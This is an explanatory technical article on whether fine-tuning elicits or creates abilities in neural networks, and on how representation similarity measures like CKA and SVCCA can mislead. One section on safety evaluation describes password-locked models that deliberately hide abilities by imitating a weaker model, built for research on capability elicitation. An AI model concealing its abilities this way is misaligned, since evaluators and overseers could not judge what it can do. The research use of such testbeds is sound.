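# Representation similarity, weight distance and model diffing as evidence of what fine-tuning adds to a network

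## Elicitation, new learning and the argument from a small change

Fine-tuning means training a trained neural network further, usually on far less data than the original training. Developers fine-tune nearly every language model before releasing it, for example to make it follow instructions or solve mathematics problems more reliably. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning brings out abilities the network already had or adds new ones. Test scores can rise in either case, so since at least 2019 some researchers have compared the network's internal numbers before and after fine-tuning. A small difference is often taken as proof that the network already had the ability.

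### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers are called weights. A mid-sized language model has about eight billion weights, arranged in matrices across successive layers. A fragment of text (a token) enters as a list of numbers, each layer multiplies the list by its matrices and applies some fixed functions, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Training software measures the prediction's error, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. In pretraining, the first stage, the task is to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Here, "base model" means the network before whichever fine-tuning is under study, even if it has already been fine-tuned. Elsewhere, the term often means the network at the end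 of pretraining.

Activations are the numbers that a network's layers produce as they process an input, so they vary between inputs while the weights stay fixed. If a researcher feeds in 200 texts and puts one layer's activations in a table with one row per text, that table is the layer's representation of those texts. Fine-tuning changes activations only by changing the weights, and the size of the weight change does not determine the size of the activation change. When a weight matrix W becomes W + ΔW, its output for a given incoming vector z changes by ΔW·z, which can be zero for some inputs even if ΔW is large.

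Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a prompt x and a desired response y, raising the probability of the responses by minimising the average of −log p(y|x). The formula is the same whether the responses come from people, a stronger model or the base model's own better attempts. According to *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is often ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining. This low learning rate partly explains why fine-tuned weights stay close to the base weights.

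In reinforcement learning the network writes its own responses, a program or a second network scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many versions subtract a penalty for straying from the base model, which they measure by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution over outputs lies from another. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write out what this objective favours. With base probabilities p₀, reward R and penalty strength β, the ideal end point is

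q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β).

The new probability of each response is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. A response that starts out 1,000 times rarer than a rival needs a reward advantage of β·ln 1000, about 6.9β, to become equally likely. This looks like pure reweighting of what the base model could already do, and in practice a response that the network never writes receives no reward. These points underlie the common view that reinforcement learning "only sharpens" a base model. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a study of small models in a synthetic world, rejects this view as a general law, stating that whether it holds "is not a property of RL". When a run fails to start improving, the study suggests using a larger budget, repeating problems, or continuing the run instead of restarting it.

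### Elicitation and new learning

Elicitation is fine-tuning that makes a network use an ability or knowledge it already had, while new learning gives the network an ability or knowledge it lacked. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can do either.

If a model saw plenty of French in pretraining but answers English questions in English, fine-tuning it on French answers so that it replies in French is elicitation, because the vocabulary and grammar came from pretraining. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) fine-tuned 18 language models through small add-ons to the weight matrices, then replaced each add-on's output with its average over many inputs, a constant vector. On behaviours such as answering in a given language, persona or format, these constants alone kept 88% of the gain. A constant vector is the same for every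 prompt, so the unchanged weights must be what picks the French word for "bridge" in one answer and for "tax" in the next.

Suppose someone invents a town, writes fifty documents saying that its lighthouse burned down in 1911, and fine-tunes a model on them. If the model then gives the right year, it has learned something new, because no prompt could have drawn that fact out of the base model. The arbitrary letter cipher and lookup table that Gröger and colleagues tested are a comparable case, and there the constants kept less of the gain, 74%. Even here the base model contributes a good deal, because it could already use a table before fine-tuning added this one.

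The fact has to be invented, because the base model may already have some latent knowledge of a real one, even if it is obscure. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on pairs of medical terms and their code numbers from a standard catalogue, the Human Phenotype Ontology. Among the terms for which the base model had some latent knowledge, those with more of it reached their final accuracy sooner. A base model that answers wrongly can therefore still have a weak association that fine-tuning merely strengthens, although the study calls this interpretation somewhat speculative.

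A new combination of old skills is hard to classify as either elicitation or new learning. Suppose a model can do each of the ten steps in a proof but picks the right step only one time in ten. It will complete the proof about once in ten billion attempts, so nobody would ever have seen it succeed. After fine-tuning it succeeds routinely, using only steps it could already do.

Li and Liu handle such cases by asking what the base model can practically produce within a finite budget, which they call its accessible support. Some behaviours are common, while others are rare but turn up under repeated sampling, and making those reliable still counts as elicitation. A third group lies behind a "barrier" of unlikely intermediate steps, near the limit of what the model can reach. The ten-step proof belongs to this group, so whether it counts as elicitation depends on how many samples the budget allows.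 Jain and colleagues instead define a network as having a capability if a simple linear readout from some layer yields the correct output, whether or not the network ever displays it. The two definitions can give different answers for the same network. For combined skills, it seems better to say which parts were old and which were new than to argue over a single label.

### Why the difference matters

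Anyone who judges the safety of a model needs to know what others could make it do. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can give identical scores before any fine-tuning. Reaching good performance from there takes far less training if the ability is latent. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. A person with little data and computing power may therefore be able to unlock a dangerous ability that is latent, whereas they would first have to teach the model one that is absent. *Bits That Count* draws the same contrast and measures it by excess description length, which is roughly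 the predictive information that a model takes in from its training data.

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn latent abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. To practise on cases with a known answer, researchers have deliberately built models with hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, the models show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning that restores the ability without the password is elicitation by construction, so these models are useful for checking any method meant to distinguish elicitation from new learning.

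The distinction also decides how to read weak-to-strong experiments. In 2023 a group at OpenAI wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a weak model as a stand-in for the people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and let it label fresh examples, with its mistakes left in. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those flawed labels. A copy of the large model fine-tuned on correct labels gave the ceiling. Their score was

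performance gap recovered = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model),

so a student at 75% accuracy, between a weak model at 60% and a ceiling of 90%, scores 0.5. GPT-4 with labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

Burns and colleagues suggested that a student can beat its teacher, rather than copy its mistakes, because the labels only need to "elicit what the strong model already knows". This explanation is hopeful, but it limits what we can learn from the experiment about superhuman models. As the group warned, the pretraining text very probably contained material much like the test questions, and on many tasks the largest models did about as well from five examples in a prompt as from fine-tuning. Knowledge that no human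 wrote down might be much harder to elicit. In a side experiment with image models, whose pretraining used no labels, the student still beat its teacher, so the effect does not depend entirely on leakage from pretraining.

Burns and colleagues added that, in successful elicitation, "we should not need to change the model too much" internally.

### From a measured change to a verdict

How much a model has changed depends on what one measures, and there are four families of measure. Representation similarity compares the activations of the base and fine-tuned networks on the same inputs, usually with SVCCA or CKA, scores that are close to 1 when the networks arrange those inputs similarly. Weight distance is the size of the update (the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights), usually relative to the size of the base weights. Update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value is unchanged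 after fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found it high after reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. Model diffing is the search for features or circuits that differ between the networks. A feature is a direction in the activations that tracks a recognisable property of the text, and a circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task.

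The small-change argument then runs as follows.

1. The measure gives a small reading: high similarity, a short distance, few changed weights or few changed features.
2. A small reading means that the network's internal computation changed little.
3. If the computation changed little, the new performance rests on what was already there.
4. So fine-tuning elicited the ability.

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) give an early, clear example in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*. They studied small image classifiers initially trained to be able to learn a new task from a few examples. In every layer but the last, similarity before and after this adaptation was almost 1, which suggested to them that the layers "do not change much during adaptation, but mostly perform feature reuse". When they blocked all change in those layers, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points with one example per class and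 2.1 points with five. This result is much stronger evidence than the similarity scores because it directly tests whether the task needed the change.

Recent work on language models follows the same pattern. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) takes step 2 when it says that a CKA of 1 means fine-tuning left the representation at that layer "unchanged". Li and Liu infer "local reweighting, not capability creation" from a small KL divergence, which measures how close the outputs are rather than the internals. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems shifted only a few features, mostly related to formatting, and concluded that it "primarily elicits capabilities the model already possesses". They too had other evidence.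 In one test, the base model solved all 29 problems that a model had got right only after reinforcement learning, each within 64 attempts. They also found that much longer training brought a modest gain in reasoning itself.

The large-change argument is the mirror image.

1. The measure gives a large reading.
2. A large reading means that the internal computation changed a great deal.
3. If the computation changed a great deal, the new performance rests on something that was not there before.
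4. So fine-tuning taught the network something new.

Raghu and colleagues included this in their definition of "rapid learning", their alternative to feature reuse, which meant "large representational and parameter changes". Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) come close to doing the same in *PRISM*. They compared reinforcement learning with the stage before it, a long run of further training on mathematics, code and science. The earlier stage noticeably changed more than 90% of the weights, which they call "dense restructuring", while reinforcement learning changed about 5%, which they call "sparse refinement". They also write that the earlier stage "teaches models to reason". Their evidence for this is that the models' answers became many times longer, but a reader could easily mistake the weight counts for proof.

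The large-change and small-change arguments need different premises, so one can fail while the other holds. Burns and colleagues' remark amounts to saying that elicitation changes a network only slightly. If that were always true, a large change would rule out mere elicitation, and the large-change argument would hold. The remark does not support the small-change argument, which needs new learning always to cause a large change. Gröger and colleagues' lookup-table experiment casts doubt on that premise. They froze the network and trained a single constant vector per layer, about 40,000 numbers for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Models trained this way answered from an arbitrary table as well as those trained with far larger add-ons.

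## Representation similarity: how SVCCA and CKA compare two networks

To compare one layer before and after fine-tuning, a researcher runs the same n inputs through both networks and records the layer's activations in two tables, X for the base model and Y for the fine-tuned model, with one column per neuron. The researcher then subtracts each column's average, which leaves only the differences between inputs. In a language model with eight billion weights, a layer typically outputs about 4,000 numbers per token, so 1,000 inputs give two tables of four million numbers each. SVCCA and CKA both reduce the two tables to a single score, but their scores can differ widely. If the activations along one direction grow tenfold, SVCCA can stay at its maximum of 1 while CKA falls to 0.34.

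Fine-tuning keeps the neurons in the same order, so one could also subtract X from Y. SVCCA and CKA compare them less directly because they were designed for networks trained separately, where the seventh neuron of one has no particular relation to the seventh neuron of another.

### SVCCA: matching directions

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which works as follows.

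1. A singular value decomposition rewrites each table in terms of directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. The directions are uncorrelated with one another and come in order of variance, meaning how widely the activations spread along them from input to input. The researcher keeps the top directions until they account for 99% of the total variance and drops the rest, on the grounds that most of them are noise.
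2. Canonical correlation analysis finds a combination of X's remaining directions and a combination of Y's whose values over the n inputs correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation is ρ₁. The next best pair, uncorrelated with the pair already found, gives ρ₂, and so on until the smaller set runs out of directions.
3. The score is the average correlation, where k is the number of directions in the smaller set:

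SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k.

The group had some evidence that a network's accuracy depends mostly on a few directions in a layer's output. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and projected the output of a 512-neuron layer onto the top 25 directions that SVCCA found. This gave nearly the same accuracy as using all 512 dimensions, with no retraining.

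### CKA: matching the arrangement of inputs

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment, which compares inputs instead of neurons. For each network, take every pair of rows, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The resulting n × n table, XXᵀ, has a large positive entry where two inputs push the activations away from their average in the same way, and a negative entry where they push in opposite ways. If two questions about fractions produce similar activations in the base model and also in the fine-tuned one, the two tables agree at that entry. CKA is what comes of writing each table out as a list of n² numbers and taking the cosine of the angle between the lists. A shorter formula gives the same value:

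CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. This is the linear version. Other versions replace the products of rows with a nonlinear similarity, but Kornblith and colleagues found that this made little difference in most experiments, and nearly all later work uses the linear one.

They also rewrote the formula in terms of directions, which makes its behaviour much easier to predict. Let λᵢ be the variance of X along its i-th direction, μⱼ the variance of Y along its j-th direction, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between those two directions over the inputs. Then

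CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²)).

CKA's formula becomes the average squared canonical correlation if every variance in the numerator is set to 1 and the denominator is replaced by the number of directions in the smaller set. CKA is therefore much like canonical correlation with each pair of directions weighted by the product of their variances, and most of its strengths and weaknesses follow from those weights.

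Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists use to compare brains with models, also starts from a table of input pairs, as CKA does. It usually fills the table with correlations between rows of activations, then correlates the two tables, leaving out the diagonal. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that rotating the data can change a score computed this way but not a CKA score.

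Procrustes distance compares activations directly, by rotating and rescaling one network's activations to match the other's as closely as possible and measuring the remaining gap. The corresponding similarity score also runs from 0 to 1, but it sums the singular values of YᵀX, whereas CKA sums their squares. According to *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), this makes CKA depend on the square of a disturbed direction's variance, while the Procrustes-type score depends on the variance itself. Low-variance directions therefore count for more in Procrustes distance than in CKA, though still for less than in canonical correlation.

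### Changes that leave the scores the same

Rotating one set of activations, reordering its neurons or multiplying all its values by the same constant does not change SVCCA, CKA or Procrustes scores. This is useful for comparing separately trained networks, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. But for a fine-tuned network, a CKA of 1 does not prove that a layer's activations are unchanged. They may have rotated, which would change the next layer's inputs.

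The measures respond differently to changes that stretch some directions more than others. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W. If the activations change to XA, where A is any invertible matrix, and the weights change to A⁻¹W, the product is XA·A⁻¹W = XW. The network computes the same thing, so it seems natural to want a score that stays the same. Canonical correlation does, and so does SVCCA as long as the same directions survive the 99% cut, but CKA and Procrustes distance can change.

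Kornblith and colleagues deliberately designed CKA without invariance to invertible linear transformations. They proved that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any score with this invariance gives the same result for every full-rank representation. With 4,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, for example, some weighted combination of a full-rank layer's neurons can reproduce any pattern of responses to those inputs, so two unrelated layers will correlate perfectly. SVCCA reduces the problem by discarding low-variance directions before it compares layers, which leaves fewer directions to combine.

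Their other reason was that scale is informative. Gradient descent makes the fastest progress along high-variance directions, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance directions. A score that ignores scale counts agreement in low-variance directions as much as agreement in high-variance ones.

### Two small calculations

Suppose a layer of the base model varies along ten uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1. Fine-tuning leaves all ten unchanged and adds an independent feature with variance 0.5, such as a detector that outputs about 1.4 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest.

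Write S for the sum of the squared old variances and d for the variance of the new feature. Every old direction matches itself perfectly, and the new feature correlates with none of them, so the numerator of the variance formula is simply S. In the denominator, the base model contributes √S and the fine-tuned model √(S + d²). Therefore

CKA = S / (√S · √(S + d²)) = 1 / √(1 + d²/S).

With S = 10 and d² = 0.25, CKA is 0.988. If one of the ten old directions has variance 100 instead of 1, S becomes 100² + 9 = 10,009 and CKA rises above 0.9999, although fine-tuning added the same feature and the next layer can read it just as easily. To bring CKA down to 0.9, the new feature would need a variance of about 1.5 in the layer where all ten old directions have variance 1, and about 48 in the layer with one dominant direction.

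CKA is even less sensitive to rare features. If the detector outputs 1.4 on only one input in a hundred, its variance is about 0.02, and CKA in the even layer is 0.99998. A network could learn a skill that it needs on 1% of prompts and barely change the score, unless the researcher picks inputs that require the skill.

SVCCA does no better at detecting the new feature. In the even layer, its score is exactly 1 because it averages over the smaller set of directions, which leaves out the extra one in the fine-tuned model. In the layer with a dominant direction, the 99% cut removes the new feature before the comparison. SVCCA is therefore a poor test of whether fine-tuning added any directions, though it is a reasonable test of whether the old ones survived.

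The opposite error is just as easy to construct. Go back to the ten equal directions, add nothing, and multiply the activations along one of them by ten. Its variance is now 100, and

CKA = (100 + 9) / (√10 · √10,009) ≈ 0.34.

All ten canonical correlations are still 1, since correlation does not depend on units. If the next layer's weights for that direction shrink to a tenth of their size, the network's output does not change.

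| Change to ten equal directions | Average canonical correlation | Linear CKA | Procrustes-type similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a feature with variance 0.5 | 1 | 0.988 | 0.976 |
| The same, but one old direction has variance 100 | 1 | 0.99999 | 0.998 |
| Multiply one direction by ten, add nothing | 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

A new feature can lower CKA by 0.01 or less, while a change of units can lower it by two thirds of its scale. There is therefore no threshold above which a layer counts as unchanged. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also objects that CKA's values "do not carry any intuitive meaning".

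### New features may well have low variance

The calculations matter because there is some evidence that abilities a network has just learned do not usually take up a lot of variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two unrelated facts about a list of 32 binary digits. The easy one was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits added up to an odd number. By the end of training, the networks got both right on lists they had never seen, using the same layer and the same kind of simple readout for both answers.

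But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard feature about 5%. If each feature occupied a single direction and nothing else varied, CKA between a layer with just the easy feature and a layer with both would be 1/√(1 + 5²/50²), or 0.995.

Part of the gap came from the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately, and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. As the networks slowly learned the hard feature, the easy feature's variance grew well beyond its earlier level. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a complicated feature can be computed in many ways, which spreads its variance over several intermediate patterns. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern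 of its four digits.

This is a problem for the small-change argument. Anything that fine-tuning adds is by definition learned late, and the abilities people most want to know about tend to be complicated. Late learning and complexity should both keep an ability's variance low, so high similarity is roughly what one would expect whether or not the network learned something. The evidence comes from small networks on artificial tasks. Similar biases appeared in transformers (the design behind today's language models) and in image networks, but some combinations of design, training method and task shifted or even reversed them.

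*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects comparisons between networks. By RSA, networks that had learned both features looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. If the easy-only network were a base model and the two-feature network its fine-tuned version, they would get a high similarity score even though the fine-tuned model has an entire ability that the base model lacks. In some cases, networks trained only on hard features resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier features.

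### Too few inputs push CKA up

Standard CKA also has a statistical bias, which is worst when a layer has many more neurons than the researcher has inputs. Murphy and colleagues give an approximate formula for the score between two tables of unrelated random numbers. For tables of equal width, with p columns and n rows, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1).

With 4,000 neurons and 200 texts, noise would score about 0.95. With 1,000 texts it would score 0.80, and with 40,000 it would still score 0.09. The inflation comes from the diagonal of the n × n tables, which compares each input with itself. Those entries are always positive, and with many neurons and few inputs they outweigh all the others. The activations of real networks vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have neurons, so the true noise floor is lower than the formula suggests, but a researcher has to measure it to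 know how much lower.

Murphy and colleagues tested this by comparing a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables that had the same number of rows but between 10 and 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose towards its maximum as the number of columns grew. They then compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the recordings, so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one, barely lowered the score for brain scans and did not lower it at all for magnetic recordings.

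A debiased version of CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues added in an update to their paper, corrects this bias by removing the diagonal terms. Its values range from −1 to 1. On random and shuffled data it gave zero, the correct result. With the pictures in the right order, it found a small positive similarity to the networks for the scans and none for the magnetic recordings, although standard CKA had made those recordings look well aligned with the networks.

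Upward bias in similarity scores narrows the range available for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. If unrelated layers would score 0.9 on a given set of inputs, a score of 0.97 is much weaker evidence of similarity than it appears.

### Low scores from networks that do the same thing

The errors described so far mostly make networks look too similar. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that CKA can also come arbitrarily close to zero for two networks that compute exactly the same function. For example, suppose a layer represents two uncorrelated features of equal variance, colour and shape. Network A has M identical copies of the colour neuron and one shape neuron, while Network B has one colour neuron and M identical copies of the shape neuron. In each network, the copies split the original neuron's outgoing weight equally, so every later layer receives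 the same totals and both networks always give the same output.

In network A the variances of colour and shape are M and 1, and in network B they are 1 and M. The variance formula gives

CKA = (M·1 + 1·M) / (M² + 1) = 2M / (M² + 1).

CKA between the two layers is 0.20 with ten copies and 0.02 with a hundred. Canonical correlation is perfect in both cases, because a linear map turns either layer into the other exactly. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that "low raw CKA by itself proves little".

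A mathematical proof also supports CKA. When linear CKA is very close to 1, some rotation and rescaling will nearly align the two sets of activations. But the remaining mismatch is small only relative to total variance, so it can easily include a new feature that accounts for half a percent of the variance.

Duplication is one of several ways to rewrite a network without changing what it computes. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) also considers rescaling features and adding redundant ones. It cites a result by Braun and colleagues that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with differently arranged activations, and different functions with identically arranged ones. The second case is possible because a layer's activations do not depend on the weights that come after it. If fine-tuning changed only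 the last layer, every earlier layer would have a similarity score of 1, however much the network's output changed.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to train networks to solve a task in a new way by penalising similarity to a network that already solved it. They realised that a network could escape a CKA or RSA penalty by keeping the old solution in one part of its activity and filling the rest with irrelevant noise. In the formula for an added feature, this means making d very large. If the new network keeps ten old directions of variance 1 and adds an irrelevant one of variance 100, its CKA with the old network is 0.03. Qian and Pehlevan instead measured how well the new network's activity predicts the old network's, and noted that canonical correlation would also have avoided this problem.

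Ordinary design choices can lower similarity between networks that solve a task in much the same way. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, and found that both SVCCA and CKA grouped them by architecture even when they had learned the same task. According to Qian and Pehlevan's description of that work, the networks often shared the same underlying solution.

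### Moving CKA on purpose

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that when some inputs' activations shift together in one direction while the others stay where they are, CKA between the original and altered tables approaches a limit as the shift grows. This limit is usually small, and it is lower when either the shifted or the unshifted group contains fewer inputs. A single extreme outlier can therefore bring the score near zero even if the two tables match on tens of thousands of other inputs.

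One test of this used the activations of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Moving the activations for one class of images progressively farther away, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes, reduced CKA between the original and altered activations to about zero. The same linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for a single image also lowered CKA, but only when they were moved a very long way.

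The group then trained the network to produce CKA values they chose while keeping its outputs the same. Here they compared the layers of one network with each other. The original network was 85.9% accurate. A version trained to make all its layers look alike scored 85.5%, and a version trained to make them all look different scored 85.4%. They also produced grids of CKA values in the shape of a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin, and accuracy fell by no more than 0.6 points. In the network whose layers looked alike, training had pushed a set of images from one class far away from the rest, much as in their theorem.

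People don't fine-tune language models to produce a chosen CKA map, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. Fine-tuning also starts from the base model and usually moves in small steps, so it is unlikely to copy a neuron a hundred times. Outliers are a more realistic concern. Researchers noticed large blocks of layers with nearly identical representations in very wide or deep networks, and later work traced the pattern to a few dominant inputs.

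Davari and colleagues also found that the early layers of a network trained normally had fairly high CKA with those of a network trained on random labels, and even with those of an untrained network. The scores were high although the filters in these layers, which pick out simple visual patterns, looked completely different and were not equally useful. They also cite *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), which found that CKA hardly changes when researchers delete low-variance directions, even if the deletion makes a simple readout much less accurate.

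### What CKA gets right

CKA became popular because it passed a test that earlier measures failed. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting weights. For every layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another. Since the copies had the same design and training, the third layer of one should match the third layer of another.

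CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time. SVCCA was right 10% of the time when the correlations were averaged and 15% when their squares were, compared with 1% and 11% for plain canonical correlation. Using linear regression to predict one layer's activations from the other's was right 45% of the time. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every measure did reasonably well.

This is good evidence that variance carries information about where a layer sits in a network, and that canonical correlation discards too much of it. It is weaker evidence for using CKA in fine-tuning studies. All ten copies had learned the same task, so a measure could do well on the test by detecting the broad structure they shared. It did not have to detect one extra ability in an otherwise similar layer, which is where weighting by variance does the most harm.

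High CKA between layers can still correctly indicate that some of them contribute little. Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, and more than half of the layers then had high CKA with the last one. They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were contributing almost nothing.

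## What representation similarity shows in fine-tuned networks

Similarity studies of fine-tuned networks are most useful when a second test, such as a classifier on each layer, supports the scores. The earliest clear example is a dispute over small image classifiers.

### The dispute over feature reuse

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) prepares a network to learn new tasks from very few examples. An outer loop uses many small tasks to adjust the network's starting weights until a few training steps are enough for each task. An inner loop then takes those few steps on a new task, for instance with one or five labelled images of each of five classes. Here, the network with the prepared weights is the base model, and the inner loop is the fine-tuning.

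Raghu and colleagues used this method on a network with four convolutional layers (the body) and a final layer (the head). Canonical correlation was almost 1 throughout the body but fell below 0.5 in the head. The head has to change in any case, because its first output may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next, so the dispute is about the body.

Freezing the body barely lowered accuracy. With five images per class, freezing the first two layers lowered it from 63.1% to 62.6%, and freezing the other two as well lowered it to 61.0%. Most of the 2.1-point loss came from the later half of the body, so that half did make some use of the extra images, but only a little.

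The group then removed the body's inner loop from the outer-loop training as well, and called this version ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". ANIL reached 46.7% with one image per class and 61.5% with five, against 46.9% and 63.1% for full MAML. It reached 96.2% at recognising handwritten characters from one example each, against 93.7% for full MAML.

This is good evidence of feature reuse in these networks. But the outer loop had trained them on many tasks of the same kind, explicitly so that the inner loop would need to change them little. Reuse is therefore less surprising here than it would be in a model fine-tuned on something unlike its earlier training.

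The similarity scores are weaker evidence of feature reuse than they first seemed. Goerttler and Obermayer (2021), in *Exploring the Similarity of Representations in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, trained the same kind of network from random weights for 200 steps to classify handwritten digits in the ordinary way. Its early layers also hardly changed, although they had no learned features to reuse, probably because early layers are far from the output and receive smaller corrections.

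This experiment shows that a layer can stay the same even when earlier training put nothing useful there. It does not rule out every kind of reuse, because random filters can still be of some use to the layers above them.

To judge how small the inner loop's changes were, Goerttler and Obermayer also compared them with the outer loop's changes late in training. Especially in the early layers, representations from checkpoints 10,000 outer-loop steps apart were closer to each other than to the representations after the inner loop, which took at most ten steps. Most of the inner loop's change came in its first step. They concluded that some rapid learning happens in early layers, though the outer loop was progressing slowly by then, so its changes were easy to exceed. They added that the question partly depends on how one defines reuse and rapid learning, since neither has an agreed measure.

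The body did need to change in a study of molecules. In *Making Graph Neural Networks Worth It for Low-Data Molecular Machine Learning*, Pappu and Paige (2020) used MAML to predict the biological effects of molecules, with a network that passes information between neighbouring atoms. The canonical correlation between representations before and after the inner loop was much lower than in the image classifiers, and even lower for kinds of task that the outer loop had not covered.

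ANIL also did worse than MAML. On 20 test tasks of familiar kinds, Pappu and Paige ranked five methods from 1 (best) to 5. MAML's average rank was 2.20 and ANIL's was 3.50, about the same as the 3.55 of a traditional method that uses hand-designed descriptions of molecules. The gap varied a lot between tasks. On one, MAML's average precision was 0.81 and ANIL's was 0.25, while on another ANIL's was higher, at 0.86 compared with 0.81 for MAML.

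In these two cases, similarity was high where the network did not need changes to its body and low where it did. But ANIL also alters the outer-loop training, so part of its poor result may come from worse starting weights. The need for change also does not show whether the changed layers learned something new or rearranged what they already had.

### BERT and the later layers

In 2020 and 2021, most of this work moved to BERT and its close relatives. BERT is a language model from Google that learns by filling in missing words. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned the 12-layer version on three tasks and used RSA to compare the fine-tuned models with the base model. Fine-tuning changed the top layers most, but how far down the changes reached depended on the task.

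- **Judging whether one sentence follows from another:** even the second-to-last layer kept a similarity of 0.84. Accuracy held up until the researchers froze the last two layers along with the rest.
- **Finding the answer to a question in a passage:** similarity fell steeply after layer 7, and performance suffered when three or fewer layers were free to change.
- **Working out a sentence's grammatical structure:** the fine-tuned model diverged from the base model at layer 4 or 5, and freezing did the most harm here.

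The grammar result is a problem for the large-change argument. Before any fine-tuning, a small classifier could read the grammatical relation between two words from BERT's activations with a score of 95 out of 100. So fine-tuning produced the deepest change on the task whose component skills were most clearly present in the base model. Merchant and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that assembling separate relations into a whole tree may take extra layers. If so, fine-tuning combined old skills in a new way, and a similarity score cannot show how much of the result was old.

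The fine-tuned models also stayed much closer to the base model on Wikipedia sentences, which resemble BERT's pretraining text, than on text like their fine-tuning data. A researcher who tested only on general text would underestimate the change.

Later work found broadly the same pattern. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) used CKA on BERT and a related model, XLNet, and found that the top layers changed most. A reviewer remarked that this seems a natural consequence of backpropagation, which calculates corrections from the output backwards, and Wu and colleagues agreed.

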